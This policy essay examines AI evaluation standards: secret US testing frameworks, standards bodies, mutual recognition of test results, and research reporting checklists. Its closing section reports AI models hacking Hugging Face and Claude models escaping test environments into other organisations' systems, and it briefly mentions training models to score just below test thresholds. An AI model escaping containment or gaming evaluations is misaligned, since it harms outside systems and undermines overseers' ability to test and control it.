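Formal standards bodies are slow by design. At ISO and IEC, national delegations comment on successive drafts and then vote. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Many AI benchmarks stop being useful before such a process ends. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the EU's AI Act, and they missed the April 2025 deadline. But the slow process gives a standard broad backing. American and Chinese delegations both sit on the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, which is rare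 in this field.

Large companies are well represented in almost all standards efforts. OpenAI lists nine that it has helped to found or takes part in, including the ISO/IEC subcommittee, the Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation. A start-up could not staff that many, and it might not know which standards matter. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a count of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and describes firms that are unsure which to follow or whom to hire to check them.

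One sensible approach is for evaluators and companies to draft the test methods, which depend on technical knowledge, and for a body that answers to the public to set the pass mark. The US government tried something close to this in 2026. It consulted the companies, put an intelligence agency in charge of the threshold, and finished in 60 days, but kept the result secret. NIST's public process for a testing standard, by contrast, had produced only an outline in a year.

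### The August testing framework

In May, the White House abruptly postponed a ceremony at which President Trump was to sign the underlying order, after inviting AI executives to attend (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer could share it with other partners, while some in industry wanted 14 days. The signed version allows 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

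Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and its text appeared as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to create classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

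- A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, not before public release as press reports often say, so the public may wait longer. The order also rules out using any of this as a licensing requirement. Because the benchmarks measure only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably fall below the threshold.

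The government was reviewing models before it had a framework. CAISI had testing agreements with companies, and in June the administration went much further, putting export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both models off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Later that month, OpenAI limited its new model to about 20 partners that Washington had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). After that, developers had reason to wonder what would happen if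 they refused to join a voluntary review.

Formal talks followed on benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, relaying the Financial Times). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The next day it went over the framework with companies. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The two accounts are compatible if only a few small firms attended.

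According to three people familiar with the policy, the framework exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A pre-release review would be hard to apply to many of these models anyway, because some of the leading ones come from China.

The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers expected to be able to read. The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, the names of the companies and the legal authority behind the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A week later,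 more than 25 organisations from the left and right called for its publication in a letter first reported by Gold (*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

The lawsuit has produced little. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also struck an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). No published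 version had appeared by early December.

Companies and officials have nevertheless used at least parts of the process. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The withheld records also include 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model early. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were choosing partners before the framework existed and continued afterwards. It is still unknown how many companies take part or what the government's testers do with a model once they have it.

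### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the test tasks could train its model on them, or train it to score just below the threshold. A hostile government could learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous, and the tasks may contain working methods for breaking into real systems. Attackers could use the list of trusted partners to work out which organisations had not had early help with their defences. The government also says it drew that list from companies' confidential customer lists. In its October letter, it warned that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security".

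These are stronger reasons for hiding the tasks, the threshold and the partners than for hiding the procedure. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed that evaluators publish what a test is for and how they ran it, but withhold dangerous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The US government maintains that no part of its records can be released separately, which could be true if the seven pages are full of references to the threshold. But rules on confidentiality, deadlines and how a company applies would not obviously help an attacker.

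Researchers without clearance lose the ability to find mistakes. The Princeton team learned from an outsider that its harness understated a model's ability. If the NSA's harness has a similar flaw, a dangerous model could score below the threshold. Only people with clearance could notice, and although they may be very good, there are fewer of them than there are outside researchers.

Buyers can't do much with a secret review either. Brockman's statement fits both a thorough test that found the safeguards adequate and a brief look. OpenAI itself had rated the model at its "critical" level for hacking, so the lack of requested changes can't mean the model was harmless. A hospital choosing software can't tell what the review adds, and an official writing a tender can't require bidders to comply with a text they may not see.

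Because the process is secret, developers outside it can't prepare for it. Stan argues that this favours the largest companies, which know the rules and can plan their releases around them. Secrecy also hides how many firms have joined, which matters if others are waiting for enough firms to join before they do. Even if the testing is rigorous, participation will look nominal to outsiders.

Foreign governments are in much the same position as buyers. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain didn't respond. An ally might accept an American finding because it generally trusts the NSA, just as allies often accept intelligence on trust. But that trust would give the ally no reason to use the same test at home.

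Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling". The decision makes more sense as a way to protect critical infrastructure from new hacking tools, since a few companies and agencies can run such a scheme among themselves, but it is a poor way to spread an evaluation standard.

### A body like Wall Street's regulator

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, and that CNN traced these talks to Hassabis's essay.

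FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees American brokers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. It writes rules of conduct, sets the exams that brokers' staff must pass, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules. Its member firms fund it. A similar body for AI is appealing because it could pay industry salaries and change its rules faster than a legislature could.

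However, FINRA's power comes from federal law. Almost every broker that deals with the public has to belong, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

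An AI body that companies set up by themselves would have FINRA's structure but not its power over members, because any member tempted to free-ride could resign. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults, but someone also has to make companies fix them, tell the right people when a model fails, and settle who is responsible for what. FINRA can do much of this because its members can't leave. An AI body could come close if cloud providers, insurers or large customers refused to deal with non-members, but its power would then depend on those businesses.

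Compulsory membership can also let established firms write rules that hurt their rivals. In 1996 the SEC found that large dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. The dealers disliked a group of small firms that used an automated system for small orders to trade against them whenever the dealers' prices were out of date. The association policed those firms unusually strictly and made it harder for similar ones to join. In its settlement with the SEC, the association agreed to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry.

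In AI this could happen without any obvious bias. A compulsory test that cost $5 million would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it could keep a small one out of the market. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model would exclude open weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. There might be good safety reasons for either rule, so it is difficult to tell when incumbents are supporting one for the wrong reasons. This is an argument for having outsiders on the board and a government agency that can reject the rules.

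Elon Musk has suggested that companies test one another's models before release, including those of three or four leading Chinese developers. Rivals have the necessary skill and no reason to overpraise a model, but they do have a motive to exaggerate its faults. Each developer would also have to show its unreleased work to the people most eager to copy it.

OpenAI's own proposal relies less on a single body. OpenAI wants countries to build their own institutions similar to CAISI, which would agree on methods, share findings about risks and accept trusted evidence from one another. Appia would supply the common criteria. Each government would still make its own decisions, and no American organisation would write rules for everyone. But the plan depends on mutual recognition, which means one country agreeing to accept test results produced under another's authority. This has been difficult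 even for products much simpler than AI models.

### Will one country accept another's results?

Mutual recognition would reduce delays and duplicated work. If each of the Network's ten members took 30 days to test a new model, one after another, the developer would wait 300 days. Testing in parallel would avoid that delay but would occupy ten qualified teams with much the same work.

The Network has run joint tests to find out whether its members can at least measure the same thing. The first, in November 2024, was a small trial of how to test together. Institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it made things up when summarising a text. In the second, in early 2025, members translated over 6,000 prompts to see whether two open-weight models would refuse harmful requests in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The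 strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of using an AI model to mark the answers also varied, so people still had to check them.

The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on hacking. The participants said they were more interested in methodological problems than in the scores, because agent testing was so new. They came from eight countries and the European Commission, and the United States was not among them.

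The joint tests are useful groundwork, and they show that a result from one language may not hold in another, so a country has a legitimate reason to repeat some tests. No government had promised to act on another's result, so the tests don't show that any would. The Network's guidance of July 2026, which its members plan to extend to agents, should make their tests easier to compare. Even with a common method, though, each government could still insist on doing the test itself.

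About 30 countries have gone further for security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which began in 1998, a manufacturer states what its product should protect against, either in its own words or by following a shared list of requirements for that type of product. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that statement. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept. Members that issue certificates also inspect one another's procedures from time to time.

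The arrangement has saved manufacturers much repeated testing, but the certificates have often meant less than buyers assumed. In 2002 Windows 2000 received one at level 4 of 7, the highest level that members then recognised. The laboratory assessed it correctly against the requirements, but these assumed that users were not hostile and that attacks were casual or accidental. Those assumptions did not hold on the internet, so the assessment did not cover what most buyers needed to know.

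A manufacturer could also choose which country would certify its product, knowing that the others would have to accept the certificate. Lerner and Tirole analysed this kind of forum shopping, but here the lenient certifier's approval counts as much as the strict one's. Evaluations at higher levels were also slow, expensive and hard for members to compare. In 2014 members cut general recognition back to level 2. Certificates above that level are now recognised only if the evaluation follows requirements that several countries have written together for that type of product. Members can also refuse a certificate on grounds of national security, the area governments care about most.

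So members kept recognizing each other's certificates where they had agreed in detail on what to test, but scaled back recognition where they had agreed only on how thoroughly to test. This is discouraging for AI models, because few countries have agreed on a harness, a budget or a number of attempts. A certificate also covers a particular version of a product, and a developer can change a model or its safeguards within weeks, whereas a firewall may stay much the same for a year or two.

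Countries can't easily check one another's classified tests, a problem the Common Criteria mostly avoided. Its members could inspect one another's laboratories, but an institute in Nairobi or Seoul can't inspect an NSA benchmark. Close allies with access to each other's secrets might be able to inspect each other's tests. OpenAI has worked with both CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute on tests of its models, so some cooperation between the US and UK already exists. A wider agreement would probably have to leave out tests of the most dangerous capabilities, where a wrong result would do the most harm.

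Governments also want to learn different things. The August framework is about hacking, and it gives American officials and their chosen partners early access to models. Europe has a code of practice for general-purpose models, but Constantin points out that the Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. A European regulator would therefore be testing a finished product with its safeguards, weeks after American testers had looked at an earlier version. Singapore's institute has argued for testing whole systems in realistic conditions. All three aims are valid, but a result that serves one may be of little use for another.

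A first agreement could avoid most of these difficulties by covering less. The institutes might accept one another's results on a few public tests with fixed settings, such as tests of refusals in a given language, and rerun a random sample to check them. Each government would still decide what score it required. This would resemble the part of the Common Criteria that survived, and it would show whether the institutes get the same results before anything important depended on them.

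China belongs to neither the Network nor the Common Criteria arrangement. It could join an agreement through ISO and IEC, where it already votes, but that route is slow. The US and China are also unlikely to let each other's testers examine unreleased models. Open weights reduce this problem, because any institute can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking permission, as the Network did with other open models in its language tests. The results would come after release, too late to keep the model from spreading, but they could still help a ministry or bank decide whether to use it.

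## What gets researchers to follow a common evaluation standard?

Researchers can start following an evaluation standard without approval from a government or a board of directors. The main obstacles are time and credit. Documenting a harness, recording every software version and repeating runs can take days, and a rerun may cast doubt on what looked like a clear improvement. Journals and conferences prefer new findings, so a team that spends a month checking someone else's result may have nothing to publish. Creating a benchmark usually earns more credit than using an old one, because later users cite its creators.

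Published results fit these incentives. Batzner and colleagues maintain a collection of test results covering 2,273 benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a related collection and found that, for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

Readers bear much of the burden of poor reporting. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe finding two scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on the same programming benchmark. After reading for an afternoon, they still didn't know which to cite. The two testers had used different harnesses, and neither had lost anything by leaving out the details. This makes full reporting partly a free-riding problem, so researchers may need a reward or a penalty as well as encouragement.

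### What happened in medicine

Medical journals have been trying to improve reporting for three decades. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. One item is how the researchers kept doctors from knowing which treatment the next patient would get, known as allocation concealment. A doctor who knows can steer sicker patients into one group, which biases the comparison.

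More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*. Endorsement is often just a sentence in the instructions to authors. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes an experiment open only to journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't require a completed checklist.

Even so, endorsement seems to help. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, though only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict threshold. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately and about 60% more likely to explain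 how the researchers chose the sample size.

None of those evaluations was a randomised experiment, so endorsing journals may simply have been better edited. Three of the review's five authors also sat on CONSORT's executive. *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, which covers 177 stroke trials, provides some independent support. Endorsement was still associated with fuller reporting after the researchers adjusted for the journal's impact factor and publication period.

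Reporting remains far from complete. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used a language model to check 21,041 open-access trial reports. Reports contained 27% of the checklist items before 1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% after 2010. Only 16% of reports described allocation concealment, and 2% gave information on how to find the trial's protocol. The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller, because the model made some mistakes and its check didn't cover details published in separate protocol papers. Part of the improvement came too early for CONSORT to have caused it.

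Making authors submit a checklist doesn't ensure that they report what they tick. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) looked at 12 trials from three journals that require a CONSORT checklist. Six of the trials needed a special version of the checklist, and none of their authors had used it. Of the other six papers, only one fully matched its authors' answers on the six items examined. The sample is tiny, but this is a poor result for a compulsory form.

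Checking manuscripts against the standard works better. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* to ordinary peer review or to peer review plus a check by someone who knew CONSORT well. The checker looked for eight core items and told the authors exactly what to add. After revision, the checked papers adequately reported about 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the others. The gain was 1.4 items (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.6) after adjusting for the quality of the original manuscripts. The interval is wide, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for six rejected papers. But because the papers were assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between journals.

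The check took an average of 87 minutes per paper. If no one does it, papers can go to reviewers without even a compulsory form. *BMJ Open* required a CONSORT checklist, but its editors sent 4 of 28 trial reports to reviewers without one.

### Checklists at AI conferences

AI conferences set requirements for papers, much as medical journals do. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried out a reproducibility checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers and made it compulsory for submissions in 2019. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), 34% of those asked said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a submission. By 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, including whether a paper gave suitable error bars and enough detail to reproduce its main results.

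NeurIPS now rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist, according to the template printed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). But authors can satisfy that rule by filling in the form. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) explains that a similar checklist at language-processing conferences required authors to say whether they had included each piece of information, but not to include it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) similarly argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution."

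Researchers often put little effort into their checklist answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing whose checklist has 23 questions. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers were empty, too brief or otherwise inadequate. About 6% of checklists contained contradictions, such as a "no" to a general question and a "yes" to one that depended on it. The papers were accepted despite these problems.

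Jinnath and Zhao also discuss the earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Careful authors may both answer "yes" more often and write better papers. But authors who think reviewers reward a "yes" have a reason to give one even when it isn't true, and some had given the same answer to every question.

An AI model could reduce the work of checking. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare authors' checklist answers with the text of 234 voluntarily submitted papers. The follow-up survey drew 78 responses, and over 70% of respondents found the tool useful. However, the researchers could raise a paper's score by having an AI rewrite the justifications with invented details. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4,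 but no model can verify from a paper alone that the authors ran the experiment they describe.

### What AI researchers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed the benchmark's version, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the other four, on older benchmarks, averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models or identified the exact software environment.

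One person did all the scoring, and some decisions were debatable. For example, the paper that introduced the programming benchmark SWE-bench got zero for its harness, but another scorer might have marked that field as not applicable. The older benchmarks generally don't use agent harnesses, which may explain part of the gap between the averages.

Reuel and colleagues examined far more results, about 102,000 from 30 organisations. They looked for the minimum settings needed to rerun a test, such as the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the maximum length of an answer. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, they had reports from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' reports included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' included none.

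Some of these gaps may exist because leaderboards dropped settings that the testers had recorded. But the gaps are consistent with the low grades that three developers' model reports received under STREAM. Neither audit shows whether conference checklists have improved reporting, because neither compares similar papers written with and without a checklist. Medicine has at least some such comparisons.

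### Making good reporting the default

Filling in another form by hand often duplicates work that researchers have already done, which Reuel and colleagues argue is one reason such forms haven't spread. Software can record most of the information instead. Inspect, an open-source testing program that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024, lets a researcher specify the tasks, how the model should attempt them and how to mark the answers. It then runs the test and saves a log of the settings, messages and number of tokens used. If the eight agent papers had included such logs, readers could have estimated the cost themselves.

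Every Eval Ever, the shared format from Batzner and colleagues, accepts converted Inspect logs, and an automatic check catches missing or invalid entries. People who contribute a lot can become co-authors, so sharing old results earns some of the credit that usually goes to new ones. The collection had grown to more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so others have a good reason to reuse the results.

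This approach suits researchers who are willing to report more but are short of time. It works less well for those who would rather not disclose a setting, since they can still withhold the log. Across the 31 formats in the collection, an average of only 23% of results include the temperature. A shared format can make that omission visible, but researchers still have to supply the temperature themselves.

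Using the same software doesn't guarantee running the same test either. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a widely used testing program, on three models. In one benchmark, the new run used different examples from the official run because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. In another, the official records for one group of models contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The team could trace these problems because it had the individual answers as well as the averages. A default can also spread a mistake, as would have happened if every laboratory had adopted the Princeton team's CORE-Agent harness.

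### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University (July 2026), sets out the most detailed plan for getting AI safety researchers to adopt common rules, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Its eight principles include releasing code and data, reporting failed experiments, listing what remains uncertain and letting independent teams try to break important results. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an early idea has to label conjectures, note uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify deploying a model has to meet all eight principles. Researchers can limit access to dangerous material, but they have to record why.

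Navaie tried part of the approach on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with only ten in the sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

Navaie would start with conferences, journals and funders, to keep laboratories that adopt the code from falling behind. Conferences and journals would require evidence, such as a full replication package, for important safety claims, and funders would pay independent teams to try to refute those claims. Regulators and public buyers would follow later.

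Medical journals that endorsed CONSORT kept publishing incomplete reports, so authors could get published without complying. This doesn't support Navaie's argument for using CONSORT as a model, which is that it makes compliance "strictly worthwhile by tying it to publication access." A conference that copied the usual form of endorsement could expect a modest improvement at best.

Another part of ECAISA looks more promising. Conferences and funders would check a random sample of papers and projects for the materials their authors claimed to have released, and a lottery would choose some of the major safety claims for independent testing. This is closer to the *BMJ Open* experiment. If each check took 87 minutes, as it did for Blanco and colleagues, covering all 3,214 papers in the EMNLP study would take about 4,660 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A random tenth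 would take about 470 hours. Rerunning the experiments would take much more work, so conferences would have to reserve it for the most important claims.

Random checks deter people only if the penalty for failing one is large enough. Suppose an author saves 20 hours by not documenting an experiment, and getting caught would be as bad as losing 300 hours of work, perhaps because the conference withdraws the paper. With a 10% chance of a check, the expected penalty is 30 hours, so the author is better off documenting the experiment. With a 5% chance, it is only 15 hours, and the author is better off skipping the work. ECAISA calls for publishing the overall results of spot checks, which would be useful but would hardly worry an individual author, so conferences would need to add a penalty.

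Evidence from medicine also gives some reason to doubt that funders and regulators can fix reporting just by being involved. Srinivasan and colleagues found that trials with US federal funding reported 65% of checklist items, and trials with industry funding 64%. Trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration reported 61%, compared with 67% for other trials, a difference the researchers considered too small to matter in practice. These comparisons don't test what would happen if a funder withheld money until the report was complete. Another approach, paying teams to challenge published claims, directly addresses the problem that replication rarely earns researchers much.

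ECAISA is still untested. Navaie proposes a trial comparing projects that follow the code with projects that work under existing rules, and it would be sensible to run this before many conferences adopt the code. Navaie also warns that the extra work could favour rich laboratories, and suggests giving others free computing time and shared testing tools. Conferences can't stop a frontier developer from publishing on its own website, so the plan would have most influence over academics, although Reuel and colleagues found the worst reporting among developers.

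### Could common rules slow the field down?

Besides locking in mistakes, strict common rules could discourage exploratory work in a young field, as Navaie acknowledges. Reporting rules are less likely to do this because they let researchers choose their methods. CONSORT asks authors to say who was unaware of which treatment patients received, "if done," so a trial in which everyone knew can still comply. Under a similar rule, an AI researcher could use an unusual harness as long as they described it.

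Reporting rules take time to follow and can become outdated. For example, temperature is a basic field in Reuel and colleagues' scheme, but some newer models don't let users set it. ECAISA goes beyond reporting by asking researchers to commit to an analysis plan in advance. This makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards, but it also limits how researchers work, so Navaie's exemption for exploratory research is important.

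The *BMJ Open* experiment is slightly reassuring about delay. All the authors invited to revise their papers returned them on time, and editors rejected three papers in each group. But these numbers are too small to rule out a modest slowdown, and they come from a field with settled methods. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to require and check a few facts, such as the harness, the budget and the number of runs, and leave the rest optional. Reuel and colleagues' cards already allow incomplete records and show which fields are blank, so researchers can use them for a new kind of test before anyone has agreed on how to describe it.

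## Why would an AI company adopt a standard and keep to it?

Journals can turn away a researcher who leaves out the harness, but a frontier developer can publish results on its own website and sell the model anyway. It will adopt a standard, and later keep to it, only if it sees an advantage in doing so each time. Signing takes a day and usually brings good publicity. Months later, a test may find a serious fault in a model the company planned to release that week, and keeping to the standard then costs a lot of money.

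### What a company gains and what it pays

A company can get some of the benefits of a standard just by signing up to it.

| Possible gain | Is signing enough? |
|---|---|
| Customers trust the company's products more | For a while, until customers start asking for results |
| One accepted test replaces many separate ones | No, someone has to run the test |
| The company helps to shape later laws | Largely yes |
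| A rival is less likely to cause an accident that hurts the whole industry | No, and this depends on what the rival does |

Trust matters most to developers that sell to other businesses. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it, which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessor left out. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but any buyer comparing two suppliers would want the same information. A shared test could also save developers work. If 200 banks each sent a developer a questionnaire that took 20 hours to answer, the developer would spend 4,000 hours answering them, while a single report that every bank accepted might take 500.

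A voluntary standard may later become law. A company that helped write it would then already comply, while its rivals would have to catch up.

AI companies had more reason to protect themselves from a rival's accident after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the hack as the start of the latest push for AI safety, which has put pressure on every large developer.

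Delay is probably the largest cost of keeping to a standard. If a new model would earn $500 million a month more than the one it replaces, a $5 million test that delays its release by a month costs the company $505 million in total. The company can avoid much of this delay by testing while it does other work on the model, but a bad result will still hold up the release. Companies sometimes accept that. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, though no shared standard required it to. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

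Testing can also expose secrets, because an outsider with enough access to test a model properly may learn how its safeguards work or what an unreleased product can do. A thorough test also leaves a record that the developer knew about a fault, which a court might later see. Lawsuits are a practical worry, because OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports.

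Finally, a company that tests carefully may lose ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI said in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers dangerous capabilities, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI was candid about this free-riding problem, but its policy also means that one careless company could weaken the rules at another.

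A company that expects nobody to check can avoid nearly all these costs by signing and changing very little.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find faults, to protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The White House didn't appoint anyone to check whether the companies kept these promises.

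*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed scoring guide and evidence the companies had made public. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

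A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and disclosed nothing about it. But customers and governments can't rely on a promise they can't confirm, so it is reasonable to score public evidence. The study is less useful for judging what the commitments achieved, because some companies would have tested their models anyway and Wang and colleagues had no comparable group that hadn't signed.

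The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by spring 2025.

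Twelve out of 20 is a modest success, and the deadline probably helped because anyone could see who had missed it. However, the companies chose their own thresholds, which is partly why OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's are so hard to compare. Nobody had the authority to settle disputes, either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

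### Testing agreements with the government

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can test models before and after release, and it does related research with the companies.

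This arrangement appeals to a developer because it gets help from people who understand threats to national security and can keep much of what they find from competitors. The companies may also have wanted to avoid something stricter. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering advance clearance of new models, although the talks had presumably begun well before that.

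The agreements involve real testing, which a pledge doesn't guarantee. Outsiders still can't tell how thorough the testing is or whether it led a company to change anything. Companies that take part in one scheme also don't necessarily take part in another. Microsoft has a testing agreement but didn't sign the September accord. Meta, which was not among the five companies that Axios named, drafted the accord.

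### The September accord

By September 2026, several developers had disclosed losing control of models during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The evaluations failed as well as the models, because the companies had not kept the tests sealed off.

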